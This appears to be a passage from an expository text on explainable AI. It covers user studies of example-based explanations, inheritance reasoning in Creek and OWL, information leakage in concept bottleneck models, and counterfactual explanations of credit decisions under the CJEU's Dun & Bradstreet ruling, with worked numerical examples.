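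It is harder to judge whether HIVE should have hidden the scores. If participants had seen the totals, they could have found the network's answer by picking the largest number, without examining any birds. But a real user would have those numbers, and a lead of 6.3 to 6.1 would be a useful warning. Kim and colleagues left out most of the technical detail after pilot studies, because a full ProtoPNet explanation has ten prototypes with their source photographs, heat maps, scores and weights. HIVE therefore shows what people can do with the pictures, which are probably all most users would look at.

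### Examples made errors seem less wrong

Kenny and colleagues tested twin systems on people in three studies. Participants judged a network's classifications of handwritten digits, with or without similar training images, and between 3% and 60% of the classifications were wrong. The only effect of the examples was that people rated the errors as less incorrect. Errors reduced trust, starting from an error rate of about 3%, and the examples did not increase it.

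*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two experiments on a twin system, with 349 people in total. In both, examples made wrong classifications seem more correct to participants. Almost anyone can tell a 6 from a 0, so participants probably didn't need an explanation to notice the errors.

This change in how people see errors could be good or bad. A user who sees a row of zeros that look like 6s may understand why the network went wrong and consider the mistake reasonable. Another user may only become more tolerant of wrong answers. Both would give the error a higher rating, so the ratings can't distinguish the two reactions. A researcher could separate them by asking participants to predict how the network would read the next badly written 6.

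Digits are also unusually easy to judge, whereas people who need help from a classifier often can't tell the right answer by looking. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) therefore compared familiar digits with numerals from Kannada, a script used in southern India. Participants saw 42 classifications, 18 of them wrong, each with three examples from a twin system. Someone who can't read Kannada has little besides the examples to judge by, much like the people who looked at unnamed birds in HIVE. But most of the measures were again ratings of correctness, helpfulness, trust and satisfaction.

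### Choosing examples that help people predict

The choice of examples seems to affect how well people can predict a classifier's decisions. *I-CEE* (2023) presents a method that picks training images to suit what each user already knows. It would show different birds to a user who can tell sparrows from finches than to one who can't. Each image comes with the model's decision and an explanation of it. In experiments that included 100 people, users predicted the model's decisions better with these images than with images chosen in other ways. This is better evidence than any of the ratings that examples can make a classifier inspectable, because the participants had to predict what the model would do.

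Most of the newer studies of prototypes give participants an easier task. *ProDG* (2026) creates prototypes for a network after training, so its explanations are post-hoc, like a twin's. In one task, participants saw an image with two explanations, one made from the classes the network had activated most strongly and one from random classes, and chose the better match. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of many kinds of objects, they did significantly better than chance. But a random class is often easy to rule out. Users have a harder task when the network scores two kinds of terrier almost equally, because both explanations then show terriers.

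*DisParQ* (October 2026) compares three prototype models in a study of 120 people, who didn't know which model they were looking at. Half of the 42 questions were about whether a prototype stood for one consistent part, and the other half tested whether people could find that part. These are sensible things to check first, because people are unlikely to be able to use a prototype to judge an answer if they can't tell what it represents. The study didn't test whether participants could predict the network's answer or spot a wrong one.

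## Creek and OWL ontologies: reasoning by inheritance between concepts

Creek, a case-based program from Norway, and OWL, the web standard for formally defining concepts, use concepts that people have named and linked by hand. Both can explain an answer by listing the links that lead to it. Concept bottleneck models, a kind of neural network, also decide through named concepts, but they learn from examples how to recognise them. A prototype network shows people a picture, such as a bird's head, and people must work out what it stands for.

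### Why exceptions make inheritance hard to follow

In the simplest kind of link, one concept is a kind of another. This hierarchy has five concepts:

- Animal: breathes
- Bird, a kind of animal: flies
- Robin, a kind of bird
- Penguin, a kind of bird: does not fly
- Rockhopper, a kind of penguin

If the only recorded fact about robins is that they are birds, a program can still go up from robin to bird to animal and infer that robins breathe. Starting from rockhopper, it reaches penguin before bird and concludes that rockhoppers do not fly, because the more specific concept overrides the more general one.

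If the hierarchy allowed no exceptions, a reader could check any answer by checking each link in its chain. With exceptions, "birds fly" means only that birds normally fly. Suppose a program knows that Pip is a bird and concludes that Pip flies. When someone adds that Pip is a penguin, the program has to withdraw the conclusion, although every link behind it is still in place. The first answer therefore also depended on the absence of a more specific fact elsewhere in the network, and a printed chain doesn't show that absence.

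Programs can get this wrong too. Some early ones chose whichever path was shortest. In 1987, Touretzky, Horty and Thomason, in *A Clash of Intuitions*, explained why that fails. If somebody adds a direct link from rockhopper to bird, which is true but redundant, the path to "flies" becomes as short as the path to "does not fly". (Their own example is a royal elephant called Clyde, who should not inherit the grey of ordinary elephants.)

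Choosing the more specific concept doesn't settle every conflict. Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. A sceptical program draws no conclusion about whether he was a pacifist. A credulous program works out two sets of conclusions, one in which he is a pacifist and one in which he is not.

A sceptical program can still draw a conclusion that it shouldn't. Suppose the network also contains the links that pacifists are anti-military, that football fans are not, and that Nixon is a football fan. One design from the same year leaves undecided whether Nixon is a pacifist, then ignores the path that runs through his pacifism. With no path opposing the one through football, the program concludes that Nixon is not anti-military. If it printed the football path as its explanation, the reader would not learn that the program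 had ignored an unresolved question.

Touretzky and colleagues list several design choices like this one, on which equally sound systems give conflicting answers. In another of their examples, marines are typically men, most men drink beer, and chaplains are typically men who don't. George is a marine chaplain. Under one rule, the exception for chaplains overrides the generalization about men, so George doesn't drink beer. A stricter rule gives no answer. To predict the result, a user would need to know which rule the program follows as well as what the network contains.

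People may not interpret exceptions the way any of these programs do. *Psychological Evidence for Assumptions of Path-Based Inheritance Reasoning*, a 1994 paper, found that participants accepted chains of links, at least to a limited extent. But when a more specific link contradicted a general one, they tended to treat the answer as undecided instead of letting the specific link override the general one. Given a hierarchy like the one above but with made-up animals, readers who reason this way would expect the program to be unsure about the animal in the rockhopper's place.

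### How Creek explains a match between two cases

In 2004, Aamodt, in *Knowledge-Intensive Case-Based Reasoning in CREEK*, described a program that places its past cases inside a large network of general knowledge. Each feature of a case is a concept in the network, with links such as "subclass of", "part of" and "causes" to other concepts. Creek follows the usual case-based cycle of retrieving and reusing past cases, but it can recognise two features as similar even if they have nothing in common on the surface. It retrieves a case in three steps:

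1. Activate: Creek counts the features that the new case shares exactly with each stored case, weighted by their relevance, and keeps the cases that score above a threshold.
2. Explain: for features that don't match exactly, it looks for paths through the network that lead from both of them to a shared concept.
3. Focus: it picks the best case, or rejects them all.

Every link has a strength between 0 and 1. Gu and Aamodt, in *Explanation-Boosted Question Selection in Conversational CBR*, also from 2004, give the strengths for part of a network about car faults:

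- A fuel transmission fault is a subclass of fuel system fault (0.9).
- A fuel system fault causes the engine not to start (0.8).
- An electrical system fault causes the engine not to start (0.8).

Creek calculates the strength of a path by multiplying the strengths of its links. The path from a fuel transmission fault to an engine that won't start has a strength of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If a new car has a fuel transmission fault and the car in a stored case had an electrical fault, the two faults are connected because both lead to an engine that won't start. By Aamodt's formula, the strength of that connection is 0.72 × 0.8, or about 0.58.

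If the two faults also led to a second shared concept, with a connection of strength 0.5, the total would be 1 − (1 − 0.58)(1 − 0.5) = 0.79. MYCIN used the same calculation to combine the certainties from two rules. The calculation treats the two connections as independent evidence. If both depended on the same doubtful link, Creek would count that link twice and overstate the match.

Aamodt illustrates Creek with a North Sea oil rig that is losing drilling fluid. Creek ranks the stored cases, and the best one matches by 45%. That case and the runner-up both involved natural fractures in the rock, an uncommon kind of failure. The user can open a graph of the part of the network that Creek used in the match, with a text for each indirect connection. This is a process explanation, because the strengths on the graph are the ones that determined the ranking. The user can also directly test what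 the result depended on by adding or deleting a feature and running the match again.

The strengths are defaults that the designers attached to the links. The graph doesn't show where they came from, and a slightly different default can change what the program concludes. Gu and Aamodt's program uses paths to infer facts about a car instead of asking the user, and in their example it accepts an inference only if its strength reaches 0.8. In a car with both faults, the electrical path just qualifies and the fuel path, at 0.72, does not. The program concludes that the engine won't start and keeps only the electrical fault as the reason. A mechanic who then ruled out the electrical fault might expect the program to fall back on the fuel fault, but the fuel path would be too weak to support the conclusion.

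### What the strength of a chain could mean

A number like 0.72 would be easier to check if it stood for something outside the program. *Defeasible Inheritance with Doubt Index and its Axiomatic Characterization* (Sandewall, 2010) gives the numbers in an inheritance network such a meaning. A link from doves to grey birds means that at least a certain proportion of doves are grey. If 90% of As are Bs and 80% of Bs are Cs, then about 72% of As should be Cs.

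In Sandewall's system, each link has a doubt index, which is a constant times −log p, where p is the proportion. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the proportions, so the program can add up the doubts along a chain and reject the chain if the total exceeds a limit. With a constant of 10 and natural logarithms, the two links above have doubts of 1.05 and 2.23. Their total is about 3.29, so a program with a limit of 3 would accept either link alone but not the chain.

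The multiplication works only if the As are spread evenly among the Bs. Sandewall describes a park where most of the birds are doves. Most doves are grey, but about half of the birds in this park are white. If both "most" links stood for 90%, the chain would predict that at least 81% of the park's birds were grey. Both links are correct, so someone has to add a separate statement, which Sandewall calls a defeater, to stop the program from joining them. Creek's users face the same difficulty, because they can find every link in a path reasonable and still be wrong to accept the whole path.

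### Plausible inheritance

In the bird hierarchy, properties pass only along "is a kind of" links. Creek also passes them along other relations, a method Aamodt calls plausible inheritance. For example, Creek allows a location to pass along a "part of" link, so if a car is in a garage and the fuel pump is part of the car, Creek can infer that the pump is in the garage.

The designers specify which relations can pass along which links. In Aamodt's main example, dirty water has caused an epidemic, and the network contains the fact that a clean water supply is the solution to dirty water. One of the rules allows "has solution" to pass along "caused by", so the epidemic inherits the solution:

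- The epidemic is *caused by* dirty water.
- Dirty water *has the solution* of a clean water supply.
- Therefore the epidemic *has the solution* of a clean water supply.

This explanation is short and its conclusion sounds sensible, but the single relation "has solution" can't distinguish prevention from cure. Clean water would prevent new infections but wouldn't cure the people who are already ill. A branch office can also inherit the wrong location from the company it is part of, since the company may be in Oslo and the branch in Bergen. A reader needs to know only one rule and its exceptions to follow ordinary inheritance, but with plausible inheritance must also judge whether this kind of property should pass along this kind of link.

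Gu and Aamodt use the method to decide the order of questions, which was often opaque to MYCIN's users. Their program asks general questions before specific ones and cheap ones before costly ones. The question about a car's electrical system is more general than the one about its battery, and testing the battery costs less than testing the switch. The program therefore infers that it should ask about the electrical system before the switch, and it can show the user this path as the reason for the order.

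### What Creek's users can see, and whether anyone tested them

Kofod-Petersen and colleagues tried Creek in a system for hospital wards that recognises what kind of situation is under way. Creek explains why a new situation matches an old one by displaying a graph of the links between them. The two situations in their example involve the same nurse and some of the same roles, and happen at similar times of day. The nurse appears as "SPL8", and a user who doesn't recognise the code has to look through the network to find out that it refers to a nurse whose location is a doctor's office.

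This example also shows how an explanation can expose an error. The two situations occurred at 10:02 and 10:40, and Creek rated the times 95% similar on a scale from 09:50 to 16:10. They are 38 minutes apart on a 380-minute scale, so the similarity should be about 90%. Kofod-Petersen and colleagues mention in a footnote that Creek stored the times as whole numbers. It treated them as 1002 and 1040 on a scale from 950 to 1610, and 38 units out of 660 gives a similarity of about 94%. The error did no harm here, but Creek would have counted the one minute between 10:59 and 11:00 as 41 units. Because Creek displayed both the times and the range, a reader could have found the mistake by checking the arithmetic.

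Neither Aamodt's paper nor the hospital paper reports a test of whether users could predict Creek's matches or find its mistakes. The hospital researchers did observe staff, but they did so to build the network. In 2004 Aamodt named experimental evaluation as a direction for future research, including tests of how well cases and general knowledge explain things when combined.

### OWL has no exceptions

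An ontology is a set of formal statements that define concepts and the relations between them. People can write one in OWL, the Web Ontology Language, and a program called a reasoner then works out what follows. *Distributed Knowledge in Case-Based Reasoning* (2006), a master's thesis on Creek and OWL, explains that much of OWL's formal meaning comes from description logics. These logics have exact rules for what follows from a definition, so two correct reasoners can't reach conflicting conclusions from the same ontology, as two inheritance systems can about George.

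The central relation is subsumption. One concept subsumes another if the statements in the ontology imply that everything belonging to the second also belongs to the first. For example, bird subsumes penguin. The reasoner can also find subsumptions that nobody wrote down. If an ontology defines a flightless bird as any bird that cannot fly, and states that penguins are birds and cannot fly, the reasoner will place penguins under flightless birds.

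Standard OWL has no way to state that birds *normally* fly. Here is what happens when someone tries to enter the bird hierarchy anyway:

1. Every robin is a bird.
2. Every penguin is a bird.
3. Every bird is an animal.
4. Every bird can fly.
5. No penguin can fly.
6. Every rockhopper is a penguin.

The reasoner infers that nothing can be a penguin, because a penguin would have to be both able and unable to fly. If the ontology contained ten thousand statements, its author would need to know which ones led to this result. An entailment justification is a set of statements that together imply the conclusion, but no longer do so if any one of them is removed.

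One way to find a justification is to add statements until the conclusion follows, then remove any that aren't needed for it. At each step the program only has to use the reasoner to check whether the conclusion follows from the current set.

| Step | Statements in the set | Can nothing be a penguin? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Doesn't follow | Keep adding |
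| Add 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Follows | Stop adding |
| Try without 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | Follows | Discard 1 |
| Try without 2 | 3, 4, 5 | Doesn't follow | Put 2 back |
| Try without 3 | 2, 4, 5 | Follows | Discard 3 |
| Try without 4 | 2, 5 | Doesn't follow | Put 4 back |
| Try without 5 | 2, 4 | Doesn't follow | Put 5 back |

The justification consists of statements 2, 4 and 5. The program never had to process statement 6. An author who reads the three statements will probably see that statement 4 is too strong and restrict it to birds other than penguins.

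Because OWL has no exceptions, nothing elsewhere in the ontology can cancel the conclusion. A reader can check these three statements and ignore the other thousands, which would not be safe in a network with exceptions. But the conclusion may have more than one justification. If the ontology also stated that penguins are seabirds and that all seabirds are birds, deleting statement 2 would not remove the conclusion. To predict the effect of a deletion, the author needs all the justifications, but this procedure finds only one, and which one it finds depends on the order of the statements.

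A justification is a supporting explanation rather than a record of the steps the reasoner took. Many reasoners work by trying to construct a counterexample to the conclusion, and the procedure above uses only the reasoner's yes-or-no answers. A justification is unusually reliable for a supporting explanation, because the conclusion is certain to follow from it. It also shows which statements the answer depends on, and this is more useful for repairing an ontology than the reasoner's internal steps.

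### A short justification can still be hard

A justification lists the premises and leaves the reader to do the deduction. That was easy for the penguins, but a set of the same size can be baffling. Consider these statements from another invented ontology:

- Anything whose wings are all flippers is a penguin.
- Anything that has a wing is a bird.
- Every penguin is a bird.

It follows that everything is a bird. Anything with a wing is a bird by the second statement. A stone has no wings, so it has no wing that isn't a flipper. In logic, that makes "all its wings are flippers" true of the stone, so the stone is a penguin and therefore a bird. If the ontology also stated that no zookeeper is a bird, the reasoner would infer that zookeepers can't exist, and the ontology's author might study the four statements for a long time without seeing why.

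*The Cognitive Complexity of OWL Justifications* (Horridge et al., 2011) proposes a model for predicting how hard a justification is to understand and tests it on OWL users. *Measuring the Understandability of Deduction Rules for OWL* (Nguyen et al., 2012) scores individual deduction steps by how well people understood them. A program that writes out the missing steps in English could use such scores to choose the easier of two proofs, or to add an explanation at a step where a reader is likely to get lost.

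### Concept bottleneck models learn their concepts

Someone has to write every statement in an OWL ontology, and written statements alone can't be used to recognise a penguin in a photograph. A concept bottleneck model learns to do this, and is similar in general design to the aircraft network with its "climb" and "dive" concepts. The first stage scores each named concept, and the second computes the answer from those scores alone.

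Suppose a model decides whether a bird is a penguin from scores between 0 and 1 for webbed feet, black-and-white feathers, and flippers. Its second stage adds the first two scores to three times the flipper score, then subtracts 3. If the result is above zero, the model outputs "penguin". In one photograph, a rock hides most of the wings, and the scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The result is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 − 3 = −0.7, so the model outputs "not a penguin".

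A person who looks at the scores can see that the model has missed the flippers. When they change the flipper score from 0.2 to 1, the second stage runs again and the total becomes 0.9 + 0.8 + 3 − 3 = 1.7, so the answer is now "penguin". Researchers call such a correction an intervention. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) list it as one of the main attractions of these models. Another is that an overseer can read the scores directly, without a separate method to explain the answer.

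Both benefits depend on the scores meaning what their names suggest, and some training methods ensure this better than others. The designers can train the two stages separately, so that the first learns only to recognise the concepts and the second learns from the true concept values. Or they can train both stages together, so that the first is also adjusted to improve the final answer. Joint training can lead the first stage to put extra information into the scores if that helps the second.

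### A score for "penguin" that contains a broken wing

Parisini and colleagues call this extra information "leakage" and demonstrate it with an artificial task in which the right answer is yes if either of two concepts is present. In the same way, suppose a bird cannot fly if it is a penguin or has a broken wing, and a model has one score for each concept. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the pattern in the study.

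| Bird | Score for "penguin" | Can it fly? |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy robin | 0.1 | Yes |
| Robin with a broken wing | 0.4 | No |
| Penguin | 0.9 | No |

If anything above 0.5 counts as a penguin, the model has classified all three birds correctly. But the second stage could ignore the score for broken wings and answer "cannot fly" whenever the penguin score is above 0.25. Someone who saw 0.4 beside "penguin" would take it as mild uncertainty about the species. If they corrected it to 0, the true value, the model would wrongly change its answer to "can fly".

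Information theory can measure the excess. Suppose half of the birds are penguins and, independently, half have a broken wing. Three quarters of the birds then cannot fly, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether a given bird can. Knowing whether the bird is a penguin removes 0.31 bits. The leaky score removes all 0.81, so it contains 0.50 bits about flight beyond whether the bird is a penguin.

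Parisini and colleagues base two scores on comparisons like this. One measures concepts-task leakage, which is extra information about the answer, and the other measures interconcept leakage, which is extra information about the other concepts. The scores strongly predicted how models differed when somebody corrected their concepts. But such a test can take the corrections from the recorded true values, so it doesn't show whether a person would have noticed which concept needed correcting.

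In the artificial task, leakage grew as the designers gave less weight to recognising the concepts accurately. But accurate recognition does not prevent leakage by itself. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) includes a model that classifies people as male or female, and encodes the name of a basketball team within the concept "young" because the name helps it answer "male". Leakage doesn't directly harm a model's performance, so developers who check only the accuracy of its answers can miss it. The same paper tests for leakage by training one simple classifier on the true concept values and another on the model's concept scores. If the second predicts the answers better, the scores must contain information that the concepts do not.

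Parisini and colleagues describe a case in which this could harm patients. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade, which measures how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. During training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the grade score. A clinician who corrects a grade they think is wrong would then also erase the information about spread. The new recommendation could be worse, and the clinician would not be able to see why from the screen.

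### Closing the leak has a price

A hard concept bottleneck model prevents leakage by training its two stages separately and passing only yes or no for each concept to the second. The robin with the broken wing would get a "no" for "penguin", so the second stage would have to use the other concept. But if the list of concepts is incomplete, the second stage never receives the missing information. A hard version of the cancer model would recommend treatment without information about whether the cancer had spread. Its reasoning would be easier to inspect, and an experienced clinician might notice that spread isn't among its concepts, but its recommendations could be worse.

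Many designers have instead let each concept carry more information. Concept embedding models represent each concept as a list of numbers rather than a single score, which often makes them as accurate as an ordinary neural network. Parisini and colleagues argue that these models favour accuracy over interpretability. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that they may be even less interpretable than standard concept bottleneck models. A user can still switch a concept on or off, but the answer depends on the whole list of numbers that represents it.

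Other models give the second stage an unrestricted description of the input as well as the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats this bypass as a direct route for leakage, but notes that restricting such a model to its concepts can substantially reduce its performance. With a bypass, the penguin model might display the right scores for feet, feathers and flippers even though its prediction depends mainly on the ice in the background.

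A low leakage score doesn't rule that out. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated both kinds of leakage for four designs, using one training run of each:

| Design | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

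*Measuring What Matters* explains that the energy-based design's near-zero score, which looks almost perfect, arises because the model predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so its concept scores don't have to contain anything extra. Someone who read them would get a clean description of the picture but might still learn little about why the model gave its answer.

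## Credit decisions explained by what would have changed them

A clinician who uses a concept bottleneck model can change one concept score and see whether the recommendation changes. Applicants refused credit usually can't run the lender's model, but the lender can tell them how different data would have affected the result. It can report how much the applicant's score would have changed, which is a form of sensitivity analysis (measuring how an output changes when an input or parameter does). Or it can give a counterfactual explanation, which states a change that would have reversed the refusal.

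### What the Court of Justice required

European law now gives some refused applicants a right to an explanation. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as too weak.

Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that certain social and demographic data had counted equally towards it. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this did not explain the score. The explanation also seemed to be false. A second court, in Vienna, found clear signs that the information sent to CK showed very good credit, while the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

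The Vienna court, which had to enforce the first ruling, asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert said CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before hers and the six months after.

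The Vienna court then referred its questions to the Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation from the company of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough on its own. "Actually applied" calls for a process explanation, so a sensible account of why people like CK tend to miss payments would not meet the requirement if the company had reached its score another way.

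The Court was cautious about explanations of how different data would have changed the result. It wrote that the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficient to tell CK the extent to which a variation in her data would have led to a different result. National courts may therefore accept this kind of explanation, but the Court did not require it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release about the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says this kind of explanation "could in particular be appropriate". The phrase "the extent to which" leaves open whether the company should report how far the score would have moved or how big a change in her data would have reversed the refusal.

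CK couldn't check such a statement herself, but a court might. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The ruling covers fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. A scoring company may be covered even if its client made the final decision. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the Court had held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it.

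### A loan refused by six points

In this invented example, a lender adds up points for four inputs and approves anyone who scores at least 10. An applicant scores 4.

| Input | Her application | Points per unit | Her points | Compared with a typical applicant | Change that alone would bring her to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,500 | +20 per €1,000 | +50 | −10 | €300 more |
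| Loan requested | €10,000 | −2 per €1,000 | −20 | −4 | €3,000 less |
| Existing debt | €5,000 | −4 per €1,000 | −20 | −8 | €1,500 less |
| Missed payments last year | 1 | −6 each | −6 | −6 | None missed |
| Total | | | **4** | **−28** | |

Even in a formula this simple, the effect of an input depends on what it is compared with. Her income added 50 points to her score, more than any other input. But a typical applicant earns €3,000 a month, asks for €8,000, owes €3,000, has missed no payments and scores 32. Her income gave her 10 fewer points than that applicant's, and this was the biggest reason for her low score. The lender could therefore truthfully describe her income in a letter as either her greatest strength or her greatest weakness.

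One-at-a-time variation changes one input and keeps the rest fixed. If her income were 10% higher, she would gain 5 points. A 10% smaller loan would gain her 2 points, and so would 10% less debt. Income therefore looks the most important, but the comparison depends on the size of the steps. With steps of €100 for each input, income would still come first, but debt would count for twice as much as the loan. The missed payment can't vary by 10%.

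No single 10% change would be enough to get the loan. All three together would add 9 points and bring her to 13. Because the formula is a plain sum, she could work this out by adding the separate effects.

### Finding the smallest change that flips the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), proposed finding the changed application that is closest to the real one and still gets the desired answer. Their program searches for the application x′ that minimises

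λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, f gives the score, y′ is the target score and d is the distance between the two applications. The first term penalises applications that miss the target score, and the second penalises large changes. λ sets the weight of the first term, and the program raises it until the score is close enough to the target.

Euros of income and euros of debt need a common scale. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the input's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between applicants' values and the middle value. Suppose this is €600 for income, €4,000 for the loan and €3,000 for debt. The single changes that would bring the applicant to 10 then have these distances:

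- Income of €2,800 instead of €2,500: 300 ÷ 600 = 0.5
- Debt of €3,500 instead of €5,000: 1,500 ÷ 3,000 = 0.5
- A loan of €7,000 instead of €10,000: 3,000 ÷ 4,000 = 0.75

If λ is 0.01, the penalty for missing the target is so small that the program stops at a score of about 5.8. If λ is 1, it reaches about 9.96. It never quite reaches 10, because the last bit of change always adds more to the distance than it takes off the penalty. The lender would therefore have to set the target slightly above the threshold.

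The first two changes are equally small, but the applicant would learn different things from them. If the letter mentions only income, she may ask her employer for more hours and assume that her debt was acceptable. If it mentions only debt, she may pay off a credit card and never learn that a modest raise would have been enough. Any mix of the two that closes the gap, such as €150 more income and €750 less debt, also has a distance of 0.5. The program has to choose one, and the formula doesn't account for which change she can make.

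The smallest change may not be the easiest either. The applicant could ask for €7,000 right away, but the program ranks that change last of the three. One remedy is to let her contribute information, such as that her salary is fixed. Suffian and colleagues (2025) describe research that treats explanation as a two-way process of this kind.

The list leaves out the missed payment, as a lender might if it wanted to give only advice the applicant can act on. But if the record is wrong and she never missed a payment, that is what she most needs to know, because those 6 points are exactly the gap between her score and the threshold. An explanation that helps with her next application could be useless for challenging this decision. The Court of Justice held that the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people respond to a decision and contest it.

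Counterfactuals like these are easy to test for faithfulness, because someone with access to the model can enter €2,800 and see whether it approves the loan. But a correct counterfactual describes the model's answers and may reveal little about how it calculated them, so a lender using a neural network could truthfully send the same letter.

A nearest unlike neighbour, the closest past applicant who received the opposite decision, gives a similar contrast. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) treats it as the case-based form of a counterfactual. Wachter's method can use a made-up applicant, so it can often change a single input. A real applicant whose loan was approved will usually differ from the rejected one in several ways, so the reader has to guess which differences mattered.

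### An interaction that one-at-a-time variation misses

Suppose a second lender uses the same formula but subtracts 6 points if an applicant rents their home or has been in their job for less than a year. It subtracts only 6 even if both are true. One applicant would score 12 without the deduction, but she rents a flat and has been in her job for less than a year, so she scores 6 and the lender refuses her.

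| What changes | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | Refuse |
| She owns her home | 6 | Refuse |
| She has been in her job for two years | 6 | Refuse |
| Both | 12 | Approve |

When inputs are changed one at a time, each appears to have no effect. The lender could truthfully write that owning a home would have made no difference and that longer employment would have made no difference. The applicant would conclude that neither had anything to do with the refusal, when together they caused it. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out the same weakness in erasure tests.

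Wachter's objective allows several inputs to change at once, so the combined change is a possible answer, but the program still has to find it. Many search methods follow the slope of the score, which doesn't help here because the score doesn't change until both inputs have changed. Trying every combination works for a short form, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 20 single changes, 190 pairs and more than a million possible applications.

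### Changing the model instead of the application

Sensitivity analysis can also vary the numbers inside a model. A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities for how each variable depends on the ones pointing to it. Suppose a lender's network assumes that 10% of borrowers will default, that 60% of those who default have missed a payment before, and that 10% of those who repay have too. By Bayes' rule, an applicant with a missed payment has a 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.09) = 40% chance of defaulting. If the last assumption is changed from 10% to t, the chance of default becomes 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.9t), which is 57% when t is 5% and 25% when t is 20%. If the lender refuses anyone above 50%, the decision flips when t falls below about 6.7%. The lender should therefore check its estimate of t carefully, since a difference of a few percentage points could change the decision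 for everyone with a missed payment.

Changing a model's weights can also show whether an explanation depends on the model. Sensitivity maps, a common way to explain image classifiers, highlight the pixels where a tiny change would most affect the network's score. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This destroyed what the networks had learned, so any map that explained it should have changed completely.

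When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's upper layers, the simplest maps changed, but the maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, barely did. They still showed a crisp outline of the object in the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues compared this with the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without learning anything about what is in the picture. A person who saw a bird's outline light up would naturally think the network had recognised the bird by its shape, even if the network could no longer recognise birds.

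Failing this test is stronger evidence against a map than passing it is in its favour. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed that maps with no information about the network can score well, because noise changes every time. They also argued that a good map shouldn't change completely when only the network's upper layers are random, because some of the network's behaviour survives.

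The loan counterfactuals would pass this kind of test as long as the lender computed them from its current model. If the model gave 16 points per €1,000 of income instead of 20, the applicant would score −6, and the figure in the letter would have to change from €2,800 to €3,500. A stock sentence saying that the applicant's income was too low would stay the same whatever the weights were, much like the outline of the bird.

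### Counterfactuals helped people predict a little better

Researchers have proposed more than a hundred ways to generate counterfactuals but have seldom tested them on people. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review that found user tests in only 21% of 117 papers. Their own experiment compared counterfactuals with causal explanations in a task about drink-driving rather than loans. It began a series that continued in Warren, Byrne and Keane (2023), *Categorical and continuous features in counterfactual explanations of AI systems*.

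The 127 participants judged whether 40 drinkers were over the legal limit. After each answer, they saw the verdict of a simulated app, which used a standard formula for blood alcohol. One group also read a counterfactual, for example that 3 units instead of 4 would have kept John under the limit. A second group read a causal explanation, that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The control group read only that he was over the limit. All three groups then predicted the app's verdicts on 40 new drinkers without feedback or explanations.

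| | Counterfactual | Causal | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, both halves | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction, from 8 to 40 | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust, from 8 to 40 | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group judged about 51 of the 80 drinkers correctly, the causal group 49, and the control group, which saw no explanations, 47. Guessing would have got 40 right. The counterfactual group did significantly better than the control group (p = 0.003), but the causal group did not differ significantly from either. *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI (2024)*, Warren's doctoral thesis, includes this experiment and two more, with 136 and 211 people, and concludes that counterfactuals slightly improved on causal explanations.

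The counterfactual had only a small advantage, even though it contained more information. Both explanations named the input that mattered, but only the counterfactual gave a value on the other side of the limit. People still had to work out how a fourth drink would affect someone heavier who had been drinking for longer.

People given counterfactuals were much more satisfied with their explanations and trusted the app more than people given causal explanations, although the two groups predicted its verdicts about equally accurately. The control group's satisfaction was also above the middle of the scale, although the only "explanation" they had seen was the verdict. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations may lead people to overestimate how well they understand a system, as people do with everyday objects. They did not test this, which they could have done by asking participants how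 many verdicts they expected to predict correctly and comparing that with how many they did.

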